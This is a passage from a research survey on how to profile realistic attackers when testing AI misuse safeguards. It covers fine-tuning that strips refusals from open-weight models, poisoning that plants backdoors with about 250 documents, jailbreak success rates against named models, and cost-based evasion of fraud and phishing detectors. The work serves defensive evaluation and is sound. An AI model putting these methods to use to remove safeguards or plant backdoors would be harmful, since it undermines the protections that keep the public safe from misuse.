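4. A hundred people with varied skills who spend a year and up to $10 million, with the resources of a state behind them.
5. A thousand people, with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, who spend years and up to $1 billion.

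These round numbers are expert estimates, but they are easy to act on because a tester can hire one professional for several weeks and see what that person achieves. The main doubt is whether numbers meant for theft also apply to jailbreaking or retraining, where the same $10,000 might buy an attacker much more.

### What official AI guidance asks for

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1, gives fairly detailed advice on profiles. It is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the January 2025 version is a second public draft. It was still a draft in August 2025, according to a March 2026 update to Werner's (2024) article *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*.

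NIST asks developers to write "threat profiles" before training a model. Each profile names the attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the tasks on which the model could help, and the harm itself. For chemical and biological misuse, it offers three example attackers outside governments: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise or money. Developers can then describe each of them along four dimensions:

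- scientific expertise and laboratory experience
- available time
- ability to obtain materials, facilities and money
- ability to get access to models and use them well, including by retraining them on private data or evading safeguards.

NIST recommends comparing the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the relevant attacker. If the red team falls short, the developer can compensate by giving it more access to the model or by dividing a complex task into pieces, much like the leg-up in a bank test. The red team should also have at least as much information about the system as an attacker would.

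It also recommends that the developer find the lowest level of access at which the red team succeeds. The usual procedure is to fix the level of access and count successes. With the recommended method, readers could see directly which attacker profiles to worry about.

The draft does not specify how much extra access makes up for a tester's other limits. A company that can hire a virologist for two weeks, but wants to imitate one with a year to spare, has to decide that for itself. NIST concedes that organisations may be unable to simulate an attacker's time, infrastructure or niche expertise, and that realistic imitation is sometimes too dangerous or unethical. Where testers use a harmless substitute task, NIST advises choosing one at least as easy as the real one, so that a red team's failure is still informative.

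The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is more general and leaves the choice of attackers to the developer. It sets out five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, plan the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether all this is sufficient. For the first step, the institute calls it "valuable" for developers to add which attackers they have in mind and what they assume about those attackers. The institute also separates safeguards that stop a user from getting harmful help from those that keep attackers off the system altogether. An attacker profile should reflect this distinction, because an attacker with five accounts can continue for much longer in a test that doesn't include bans.

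The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary too, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models, and companies that sign it commit to testing what these models can do with at least as much skill as the relevant misusers could realistically apply, including through better prompts, added tools and retraining. Of the three documents, the Code comes closest to a firm requirement to match the attacker. But each company describes the risk scenario and decides which misusers are relevant and what they could realistically do, so two companies could both comply while testing against very different people.

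None of this guidance includes figures like those from RAND or Common Criteria, which is understandable because the rules are meant to cover many kinds of harm and numbers would soon be out of date. A tester who follows all three documents has a list of questions to answer about the attacker but must find the answers elsewhere.

### Attackers who retrain the model

If a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can download the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their choice, without having to get past a company's filters or account bans. These attackers are limited mainly by their computing power, data, and skill at training models.

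Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it described a potential attacker in unusually explicit terms. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes a technically skilled adversary who has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), can collect specialised data, and has a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers then acted as this adversary, using OpenAI's own training methods.

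The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. Then they tried to make it as capable as possible in two fields.

- In biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialised data, some of which a novice could not have put together. It improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused. Even so, it did worse than OpenAI's o3, a leading closed model of the time, on three of four internal tests and was one point better on the fourth. It also fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.
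- In cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks it never completed an attack without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already do, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion. On the other hand, the researchers did not give rival open models the same training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over those models.

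The data is a more serious limitation. Wallace and colleagues say their training sets were small and incomplete, and they didn't try to restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. A group with the same money and better data might have got further.

The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. The model would need an estimated 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. That is feasible for an attacker searching published code for flaws on a private computer, but probably not for one trying to break into a live system unnoticed.

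A developer can try to make retraining harder by removing dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. Their largest attempt to teach the models the missing knowledge used 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after that training, while safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

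This attack used little computing power, though. It ran for about 17 hours on two H200s, high-end Nvidia chips, which would cost about $170 at $5 per chip-hour. The attacker Wallace and colleagues had in mind could afford to repeat it more than 5,000 times. The result is therefore strong evidence that filtering beats the alternatives at an equal budget, but only weak evidence about a well-funded attacker. Such an attacker would also need much more relevant text, which may be harder to get than the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues also found a cheaper attack that no defence they tested withstood, which combined fine-tuning with giving the model the relevant passage alongside the question. They point out that an attacker who can find the right passage may not need the model much.

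*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives a more precise idea of how much retraining an attacker needs. The models it examines learn from protein sequences instead of text and have between 35 million and 3 billion parameters. Filtering out viral proteins made them worse on viral tasks. An attacker could restore almost all of the lost performance by fine-tuning the models on the removed proteins, though larger models required more computing power. The study estimates that one full fine-tuning run costs about $50. Filtering may therefore do little to stop an attacker who already has the removed data, at least with models of this kind and size.

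*DETER* (2026) measures how much fine-tuning in the hazardous field a protected model needs to match an unprotected one. This measure suits attacker profiles well. The testers also tune the attack's learning rate, which controls how strongly each step changes the model. Otherwise, a defence could look good only because the simulated attacker had chosen a poor setting.

Other recent results cast doubt on defences that developers add after the main training. *TamperBench* (2026) repeats an earlier observation that papers proposing such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best last only several hundred. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences against an attacker who simply keeps training. They applied each defence to four open models and attacked every combination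 at three learning rates, using 9,000 harmful questions and answers from a public dataset. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, one defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the models, and in several runs the model became harmful only as it lost general ability, which would make it less useful to an attacker.

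Zloczower and colleagues point out that the defender has to settle on a defence before release, while the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. They therefore measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during training and plotted the results as a curve. This seems a better way to report any test of retraining. A single result at 1,000 steps covers only attackers who would stop there, whereas readers can look up any length of training on a curve.

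### Attackers who contaminate the training data

An attacker may also be able to affect a model before its release by slipping documents into its training data, which is called poisoning. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the user's text contains a particular trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents across the model sizes they tested. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to make them produce gibberish in response to a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers used to assume that an attacker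 could poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which made large models look safe because they learn from so much text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

They found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, this time with a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

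The finding changes which attacker profiles belong in a test, because one person could write 250 documents but hardly 155,000. However, 250 must reach the training run, so an attacker would have to submit more if the developer's filters catch some. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors from the main training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

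*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) fills part of that gap by testing models that had poisoned text in 0.1% of their main training data and then went through clean later stages. At 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, one of two backdoor designs still affected the finished AI agent, and the other had a much weaker effect. Because the amount of poisoned text was set as a share of the data rather than a fixed number of documents, it remains unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for a lasting backdoor.

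In the same experiments, poisoned models showed the planted behaviour in at most 0.06% of responses without the trigger. Someone who tests a finished model without knowing the trigger will therefore almost certainly miss the backdoor, however many prompts they use. To cover this attacker, a tester has to deliberately poison a training run and check whether the developer's defences detect it.

### Three profiles filled in

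The table below summarizes this material as three profiles. Each entry begins with its source or with the word "guess". A guess is a starting value that a tester should replace as soon as better evidence is available. The sourced entries also involve some guesswork. RAND's figures describe people who steal model weights, and other sources describe what researchers did in an experiment, so applying either to criminals who misuse a model is an assumption.

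The computing power an attacker can use depends on their skill and access to data as well as their money. With $1,000, RAND's amateur could pay for the largest attack in *Deep Ignorance* five times over, but would probably not know how to run it or where to get the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, and that highly motivated attackers are the concern. But people can download "uncensored" versions of many open models, as Wallace and colleagues point out, so a novice can use a model that somebody else has retrained. The novice's column therefore includes altered models but no training.

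| | Novice | Skilled criminal | Well-funded group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The attacker** | | | |
| Skill | NIST: limited expertise | RAND: one capable professional | RAND: ten experienced professionals |
| Time | RAND: several days | RAND: several weeks | RAND: several months |
| Money | RAND: up to $1,000 | RAND: up to $10,000 | RAND: up to $1 million. Wallace and colleagues: seven figures for computing alone |
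| Access | Guess: one ordinary account | Guess: dozens of accounts, replaced after bans | Guess: hundreds of accounts |
| Data | Guess: whatever a web search finds | Zloczower and colleagues: 9,000 harmful examples from a public dataset | Wallace and colleagues: specialised data, partly built by experts |
| Computing power | Guess: a laptop | O'Brien and colleagues: two high-end chips for 17 hours | Wallace and colleagues: infrastructure for large-scale reinforcement learning |
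| **The test** | | | |
| Where to look for attacks | Common Criteria: public bulletins and mailing lists | Common Criteria: also conference papers and theses | Guess: also unpublished attacks that the red team invents |
| Attempts per goal | Guess: 10 | Guess: 1,000, revised after each refusal | Guess: no limit within the time allowed |
| Account bans during the test | Guess: on, and the first ban ends the attempt | Guess: on, with replacement accounts | Guess: on, but the red team gets extra access if it runs out of time |
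| Retraining of open models | Guess: none, but include altered versions that others have published | O'Brien and colleagues: up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | Wallace and colleagues: reinforcement learning to remove refusals and add skills |
| Poisoning of training data | Guess: none | Guess: none, because the reward is slow and uncertain | Souly and colleagues: 250 documents that reach the training run |

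## Cost-limited attackers in fraud, phishing and malware detection

Banks, email providers and antivirus companies were running detectors against criminals long before anyone tried to jailbreak a chatbot. Researchers who tested these detectors often borrowed their idea of an attacker from image recognition, where the attacker alters a picture so that a program misreads it, and the change must usually be too small for a person to notice. That limit makes little sense for a bank transfer, because a fraudster who switches from an Android phone to an iPhone cares only whether the switch works and what it costs.

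### Attackers who pay for each change

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replaced the limit on visibility with a price. They studied detectors that read records with fixed fields, such as the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. The attacker starts with a record x that the detector would block and changes it to x'. This costs c(x, x'), which in their experiments is the sum of a price for each altered field. They then define two kinds of attacker:

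- A cost-bounded attacker has a fixed budget ε, and uses any x' that gets past the detector with c(x, x') ≤ ε.
- A utility-bounded attacker cares about profit. If a successful attack brings in g(x'), this attacker goes ahead only when g(x') − c(x, x') ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest profit worth having.

If the disguise doesn't affect the gain, the second condition becomes c(x, x') ≤ g(x) − τ. The utility-bounded attacker therefore also has a budget, but one that grows with the gain.

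Kireev and colleagues illustrate this with a fraudster who wants to send $200 from an Android phone and can change the amount or the device. The following version uses invented prices. Suppose a fraudster has broken into three bank accounts and can take $40 from the first, $200 from the second and $2,000 from the third. For the two smaller sums, the detector accepts the transfer if it seems to come from an iPhone, which costs $30 to fake. For the largest, it accepts only the account holder's own phone, which costs $600 to get hold of. One fraudster in this position can spend up to $50 per transfer. Another has more money but wants a profit of at least $100 per transfer.

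| Amount | Cost of disguise | Fraudster with a $50 budget | Fraudster who wants $100 profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $30 | Attacks | Would make $10, so doesn't bother |
| $200 | $30 | Attacks | Makes $170 |
| $2,000 | $600 | Can't afford it | Makes $1,400 |

Both fraudsters succeed on two transfers out of three, so each has an attack success rate (ASR) of 67%, but the bank loses $240 to the first and $2,200 to the second.

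Kireev and colleagues ran their experiments on three public datasets: about 3,400 Twitter accounts (some of them bots), about 600,000 card payments (some fraudulent), and about 300,000 home loan applications. They took some prices from darknet markets, such as $20 for a different payment card, and made up others. Changing the type of device cost $0.10, and changing the email domain cost $0.20. For loans, prices ranged from $0.10 for applying on another weekday to $10,000 for each round of a scheme that raises a credit score.

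Undefended detectors did badly. Against one neural network, the attacker could disguise nearly every payment, for an average profit of $125. Successful attacks on the loan detectors brought in $400,000 to $600,000 on average, because the whole loan counts as gain.

The simplest defence is to ignore every field that an attacker can change. For the Twitter accounts, this reduced accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, and Kireev and colleagues saw no point in trying anything more elaborate. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% for payments, and from 68.0% to 55.6% for loans, which is not much better than guessing.

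They therefore also trained the payment and loan detectors on disguised records, letting the imaginary attacker spend either the same amount on every record or more on more valuable ones. On the loan data, equal-budget training hardly helped against profit-seeking attackers, and with some settings the attackers earned more than they had from the undefended detector. Value-based training worked much better. Even when it covered only attacks that would make over $1 million, it cut the attackers' success rate by 40%, with little or no loss of accuracy.

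On the payment data, equal-budget training did protect against profit-seekers. Prices probably explain the difference from the loan experiments. Making all three possible changes to a payment cost $20.30, so training with a $30 budget covered everything the attacker could do. This training also reduced accuracy so much that ignoring the three fields was the better choice. In the loan experiments, the training budget was at most $10,000, but an attacker seeking a $500,000 loan could sensibly spend far more.

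Value-based training also improved resistance to attackers with a fixed budget, so Kireev and colleagues recommend it when the defender doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect. In a further experiment, they also let the fraudster raise the payment amount. Value-based training still helped, but stricter settings no longer gave reliably better protection, which weakens the recommendation a little.

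Their model also leaves out the cost of testing disguises on the detector, which matters a great deal in practice. The attack program needs thousands of these tests to find disguises, and it can run them for free and see the detector's score each time. A real fraudster who sent a bank thousands of trial payments would lose a lot of cards.

### What happens if the prices are wrong

Defenders seldom know exactly what an attacker pays, but Kireev and colleagues argue that a lower bound is enough. If the defender's estimate is never higher than the true cost, and every disguise that fools the detector has an estimated cost above ε, then an attacker with a budget of ε can't afford any of those disguises.

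The logic is sound, but the guarantee fails if the defender overestimates the attacker's costs. Suppose a bank believes a new payment card costs $20 and trains its detector to withstand any changes worth up to $10. If cards really cost $8, an attacker with $10 can buy one and use a disguise that the bank never trained against. Overestimating every price by some factor has the same effect as underestimating the attacker's budget by that factor. Kireev and colleagues tested an underestimated budget. When they trained a detector for a budget of $10 and attacked it with $1,000, the attacker made large profits. Prices a hundred times too high would have done the same damage. Smaller errors might do much less, and Kireev and colleagues say the effect of such mistakes needs more research.

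Defenders can easily overestimate an attacker's costs without noticing. If they leave a field off the list of things an attacker can change, they are in effect assuming that changing it has an infinite price. The list in the payment experiment had only three fields. Prices also fall, so an estimate that was safely low last year may be too high now.

Against an attacker who seeks profit, the defender needs a lower bound on costs, an upper bound on what a success is worth to the attacker, and a lower bound on the profit the attacker will settle for. The defender must also have found every affordable disguise, which may not happen in practice. The search program that Kireev and colleagues used usually found the cheapest disguise or one close to it, but in a few cases the disguise it found cost over 100 times as much as the cheapest.

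Setting the prices too low is safer than setting them too high, but it can reduce accuracy. Setting every price to zero always gives a valid lower bound, but it means testing against the worst attacker imaginable, one who can do anything. The defender then has to give up every field that an attacker can change, which for payments meant losing seven percentage points of accuracy.

The same asymmetry applies when a tester uses prices to choose attacks for a test set. If the prices are too low, the set includes attacks that the attacker couldn't afford, and the ASR comes out too high. This is acceptable for putting a ceiling on the risk, but not for estimating expected harm. If the prices are too high, the set omits attacks that the attacker could afford, and the ASR comes out too low, which a reader couldn't detect from the result. A tester who is unsure of a price could run the test at both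 ends of the plausible range and report both figures.

### How phishers get past detectors

A model of costs predicts that attackers will use the cheapest method that works. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents. They found none in which attackers had used a model's internal gradients to calculate which small change would affect its output most, a method researchers favour.

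They then obtained data from a security company whose working detector used deep learning to recognise phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords and other personal details. In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about around 9,000 pages, which human experts had to review. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers selected 100 of the others, and two members of the team judged how each page might have confused the detector.

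*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the results. The phishers altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred its logo on 23, and cropped something on 20. Sixteen pages left out the company's name and 13 had no logo. The full set of counts adds up to 147, so some pages combined several tricks. These tricks are all cheap, and Apruzzese and colleagues point out that they are decades old.

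This is good evidence that simple tricks still trouble a modern detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses anything more advanced. The researchers had to guess the phishers' intentions, and a blurry logo may just be careless work. Yuan and colleagues describe the 9,000 pages as ones the detector missed, but the original researchers' slides describe them as uncertain cases. If the slides are right, the set would exclude any page that fooled the detector completely, which is the kind of page a successful gradient attack might produce. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

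Later papers have repeated the finding more than they have tested it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites it as the reason to think that gradient attacks are impractical against systems that detect intruders in computer networks. It adds that outsiders can't normally see or query such a detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) takes this objection more seriously in its test design by considering, alongside a gradient attack, an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. Adding such an attacker is sensible in any test that relies on gradients, because the attacker needs to know much less about the model.

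A phishing page must fool a person as well as get past the detector. Yuan and colleagues showed 470 people 15 screenshots each and asked which were genuine. Half saw ordinary phishing pages among the genuine ones, and the other half saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector. Three of the researchers' own four evasion tricks fooled people about as well as ordinary phishing did, but people spotted pages with the fourth, added typos, more often. People also spotted evasive pages made by real phishers more easily than ordinary ones. Evading a detector can therefore reduce the attacker's gain as well as add to the cost, a possibility that the simple version of Kireev's model ignores. Participants knew they were looking for phishing, so they were probably more alert than most victims.

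*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) found that cheap and realistic changes to phishing pages reduced detectors' performance by 3 to 10%. For some detectors, the most realistic changes had no statistically significant effect, so testers still have to check whether a cheap attack works.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* describes a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than any special algorithm. The winners' attack took fewer queries, but a phisher with little time might prefer the third-place team's.

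Facebook's spam detection has four layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the detector by sending it many queries. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so spammers may not know which of their actions led to detection. An attack that beats the deep learning model in the last layer only helps spammers who can get past the earlier layers.

Researchers gave little attention to the money and effort that attacks require. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning among the 1,549 that the four leading security conferences accepted between 2019 and 2021. Three of these 88 papers gave a cost in dollars, which covered only expenses, and none measured human effort.

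### Malware tests that were too easy

A test with a realistic attacker can still give misleading results if its sample is badly chosen. By 2018, published F1 scores for Android malware detectors were as high as 0.99, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged apps that are malware, with recall, the share of malware that the detector flags. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) suspected in *TESSERACT* that much of this success came from how researchers built their tests.

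A study tested two well-known malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. With the usual method, which mixes apps from all three years and holds some back for testing, the detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83. This method lets a detector learn from apps that are newer than the ones in the test, and malware often comes in families of near-copies. When the researchers trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

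The mix of apps in the test could matter even more. The same version of MaMaDroid, trained mostly on malware, scored 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malware and 0.30 when 10% were. In both cases, the training apps predated the test apps. The detector flagged many harmless apps by mistake, but this barely lowered its score when the test contained few harmless apps.

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a realistic test:

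1. Everything in the training data must be older than everything in the test.
2. In each period of the test, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can tell them apart by their age.
3. The share of malware in the test must match its share in real use.

The rules changed the ranking as well as the scores. MaMaDroid looked like the best of three detectors on published figures but was the worst under the rules. A deep learning detector came first, with an average of 0.64 over two years.

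In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) then checked how common such faults were. They looked for ten pitfalls in 30 papers chosen from the previous ten years of the leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. In 90% of the papers, the samples at least partly failed to represent the real problem. In 73%, the researchers had used information that a real detector wouldn't have, such as data from the future. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the text discussed only 22% of them.

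The 30 papers weren't a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. But all 49 of the criticised researchers who answered a survey agreed that their paper might have at least one of the pitfalls, and 69% thought that biased samples were common in security papers.

Arp and colleagues also measured the effect of one such fault. They combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 from Google Play. DREBIN's recall fell from 96% to 85%, and another detector's from 88% to 73%. The web address of Google Play was one of the five strongest signs that an app was harmless, so detection had relied partly on recognising which shop an app came from.

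Advice from this period conflicts on which attackers to test against. Arp and colleagues recommend testing, wherever possible, against an attacker who knows the whole system and adapts to it. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the first, Fabio Pierazzi, see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. The first approach suits testers who want to know whether a vulnerability exists, and the second suits those who want to know how much harm to expect.

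More recent work suggests that the three rules are necessary but not sufficient. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the malware study, found that detectors may not perform consistently over time even with retraining. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two malware datasets that follow all the rules and cover the same years. Five detectors all scored higher on one than on the other.

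Chow and colleagues traced this to further choices their predecessors had overlooked, such as which app stores to use and how to date an app. In one dataset, an app counted as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it. In the other, the threshold was 15, which may have left only easily detected malware. They also found that drawing the same sample in 2025 instead of 2019 produced a different mix of malware families, because old malware keeps reappearing. Of the datasets they surveyed, 95% broke at least three of their recommendations.

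Pierazzi also co-wrote this study and *TESSERACT*, so the evidence on sampling faults comes largely from one circle of researchers. But their experiments are specific enough for others to repeat, and the detectors that scored low include ones that some of these researchers had built.

### What carries over to language models

The sampling rules apply almost unchanged to AI safety test sets. If a company builds a filter from the jailbreaks it knows about in June, a fair test uses jailbreaks that appeared later. Harmful and harmless prompts should come from the same kind of source, unlike those in TRACE. Otherwise, the filter may learn to recognise the source, as DREBIN did. A list of harmful requests with obvious wording resembles a malware dataset that includes only malware that 15 antivirus programs already recognise.

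Security research on language models still has such problems. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on language models and security, and found at least one of nine pitfalls in every paper. The papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained. The nine pitfalls are mostly specific to language models and don't include biased sampling in general, so these figures can't show whether the field has improved since Arp's review. In one of the study's experiments, leaking a fifth of the test data into a model's fine-tuning raised its F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11.

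It also helps to set the attacker's budget according to the prize. A tester who allows 1,000 attempts for every harmful goal is imitating an attacker with a fixed budget. But someone who hopes to make $50,000 from a fraud will try for longer than someone who wants a rude poem, so a more realistic test would allow more attempts for the fraud.

The prices are harder to transfer to AI safety tests. Prompts don't have a fixed list of fields, as payments do. In Kireev's experiments the attacker also pays again for every record, whereas an attacker can often reuse a jailbreak. If a jailbreak costs $5,000 to develop and works for 1,000 requests, each request costs $5 plus the price of sending it. A test that counts the full development cost for every request would leave out attacks that a criminal group could easily afford.

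The biggest difference between these fields and AI misuse is how much defenders find out afterwards. Customers dispute fraudulent payments, so a bank eventually learns about many of its detector's mistakes and how much each one cost. Malware researchers can wait about a year for antivirus verdicts to settle. An AI company sees users' requests and has records of some misuse, but it rarely learns what a user did with an answer. If the model helped someone plan an attack that never took place, there may be nothing to observe. Estimates of the share of Android apps that are malware ranged from 6% to 18.8%, even with millions of examples available, and an estimate for serious AI misuse would be far less certain.

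Some of the attackers also want things that have no price. A fraudster stops when an attack costs more than it brings in, but a group that wants to kill people may be willing to spend everything it has. The minimum profit τ then has no sensible dollar value, so a fixed budget models such a group better.

The evidence that real attackers use simple methods comes from crimes that happen thousands of times a month. If one phishing page in a thousand used gradient-based attacks, a random sample of 100 pages would include none of them about 90% of the time. An anti-phishing team can tolerate missing such a page because it does limited damage. But one success in getting help with a biological weapon could do more harm than all the common misuse combined, so it is a poor reason to leave advanced attacks out of the test that they don't appear in the records.

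## Measuring attacks in queries, computation and money

Cryptographers rate a cipher by its work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break it. If an attacker can only try keys one at a time, a 56-bit key has a work factor of about 2^55 trials, because the right key is on average halfway through the list. Each extra bit doubles the work. The login terminal in the Common Criteria example has a work factor of 2,513 guesses. Anyone with a rough estimate of an attacker's resources can compare it with the work factor.

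*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers of language models report something similar. If a test allows ten tries, a model that complies on the first try and one that refuses until the tenth both get an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

A tester can account for effort by stopping every attack at a fixed budget and reporting the ASR. Alternatively, the tester can let each attack run and report the effort it took to reach a chosen ASR. Both figures come from the same curve of success against effort, so a tester who records success and effort throughout the attack can report either.

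The analogy with ciphers is imperfect because nobody can count the possible jailbreaks, whereas a cipher's designers can count the possible keys and, after years of study, may have good reason to believe that no shortcut exists. A test measures only the effort that its own attacks needed, and a better attack might need far less. The measured effort is therefore an upper limit on the model's work factor.

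### Queries

The simplest unit is one call to the target, the model under attack. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 11 published attacks against five models, giving each attack up to 100 calls per harmful request. Every response counted as a call, including refusals and practice runs, and a batch of ten responses counted as ten calls. The attack on a request stopped at its first success.

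The ranking of two attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, changed with the number of calls allowed. One attack has a language model write variants of a prompt and discard the unpromising ones, and the other makes random changes to the text. Within 5 calls, the language model's variants succeeded on 60.5% of requests and the random changes on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, the figures were 91.5% and 96.0%. Feng and colleagues saw random changes overtake a trained attack model in the same way, so the reversal is probably not specific to one target.

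Some attacks that need few queries also did surprisingly well. Eight ready-made templates, each tried once, together succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests across the five models, while seven of the eight automated attacks did worse with 100 calls. A novice who can copy templates and makes ten attempts per goal would therefore succeed on most requests to these models, which are no longer the newest. The same templates succeeded on 33% of requests to GPT-5 and 11% each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a test that used a different list of requests and a different judge.

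He and colleagues chose calls as their unit because every attack on a hosted model requires them and a tester can count them exactly. Providers also limit calls and suspend accounts that misuse them, so calls are a good unit for measuring attacks by someone with plenty of computing power but only a few accounts.

Counting calls to the target leaves out the work an attacker does elsewhere. The most successful attack in the comparison needed an average of 3.9 calls to the target, but before each call it could use a second model to rewrite the prompt up to ten times. He and colleagues count those requests separately, and none of the attacks that used a second model needed both the fewest calls to the target and the fewest requests to the second model at every level of success. They acknowledge that their protocol also ignores the length and price of each call, and the time people spent writing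 the templates.

Queries are harder to count when an attack is a conversation, because the attacker can retry a message, go back a few steps or start again. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared five such attacks in *MT-JailBench*. They first ran each attack with its inventors' settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target, then allowed each at most ten exchanges, three retries per message and no restarts. They also checked the results with three judges, because the inventors had used different judges. The table gives the ASR on GPT-5, in percent.

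| Type of attack | Original settings, up to 50 exchanges | At most 10 exchanges | At most 10 exchanges, all three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves towards the topic step by step and backtracks | 81.1 | 45.9 | 11.3 |
| Builds on small concessions | 71.1 | 65.4 | 7.6 |
| Several AI agents plan and restart | 56.6 | 31.8 | 25.2 |
| Approaches the topic through different people | 35.2 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
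| Escalates gradually on a fixed plan | 24.1 | 24.8 | 18.3 |

The attacks that relied on backtracking or fresh starts lost the most from the smaller budget, while gradual escalation lost nothing. When every attack had the same budget and judges, gradual escalation rose from last place to second on GPT-5 and ranked first on the three other models in the study. Changing the judges affected the order more than changing the budget did. The attack that builds on small concessions still led with ten exchanges and fell to last only when all three judges had to agree. Equal budgets are therefore of limited use unless success is defined the same way for every attack.

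Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, set equal budgets only within each class of attack, ranging from 5 queries for simple templates to 80 for attacks driven by a language model. Success rates from different classes therefore can't be compared directly. But Luo and Han also send the plain request as many times as each budget allows, a control that any tester could copy. Three attacks that gave GPT-4o a fictional persona never succeeded within five queries, while repeating the plain request worked for 7% of goals. On the older GPT-3.5, 80 repetitions of the plain request worked for 67% of goals, better than one of the four automated attacks in that class (59%) and almost as good as another (69%). Without this control, a reader might credit those attacks with successes that came from repeated attempts.

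### Computation

A gradient-based attack may run the target hundreds of times before it produces a single prompt, and a count of prompts would miss nearly all of that work. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, in units of a trillion (TFLOPs). Running a model with N parameters over a text of L tokens takes roughly

2 × N × L operations.

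An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4 TFLOPs to generate a 250-token answer. In each round of the gradient-based attack, the attacker runs 128 candidate texts through the model and computes gradients, which Ehghaghi and colleagues count as three more runs. At about 100 tokens per run, one round takes about 210 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues also count the computation used by the judge and by any second model that writes prompts.

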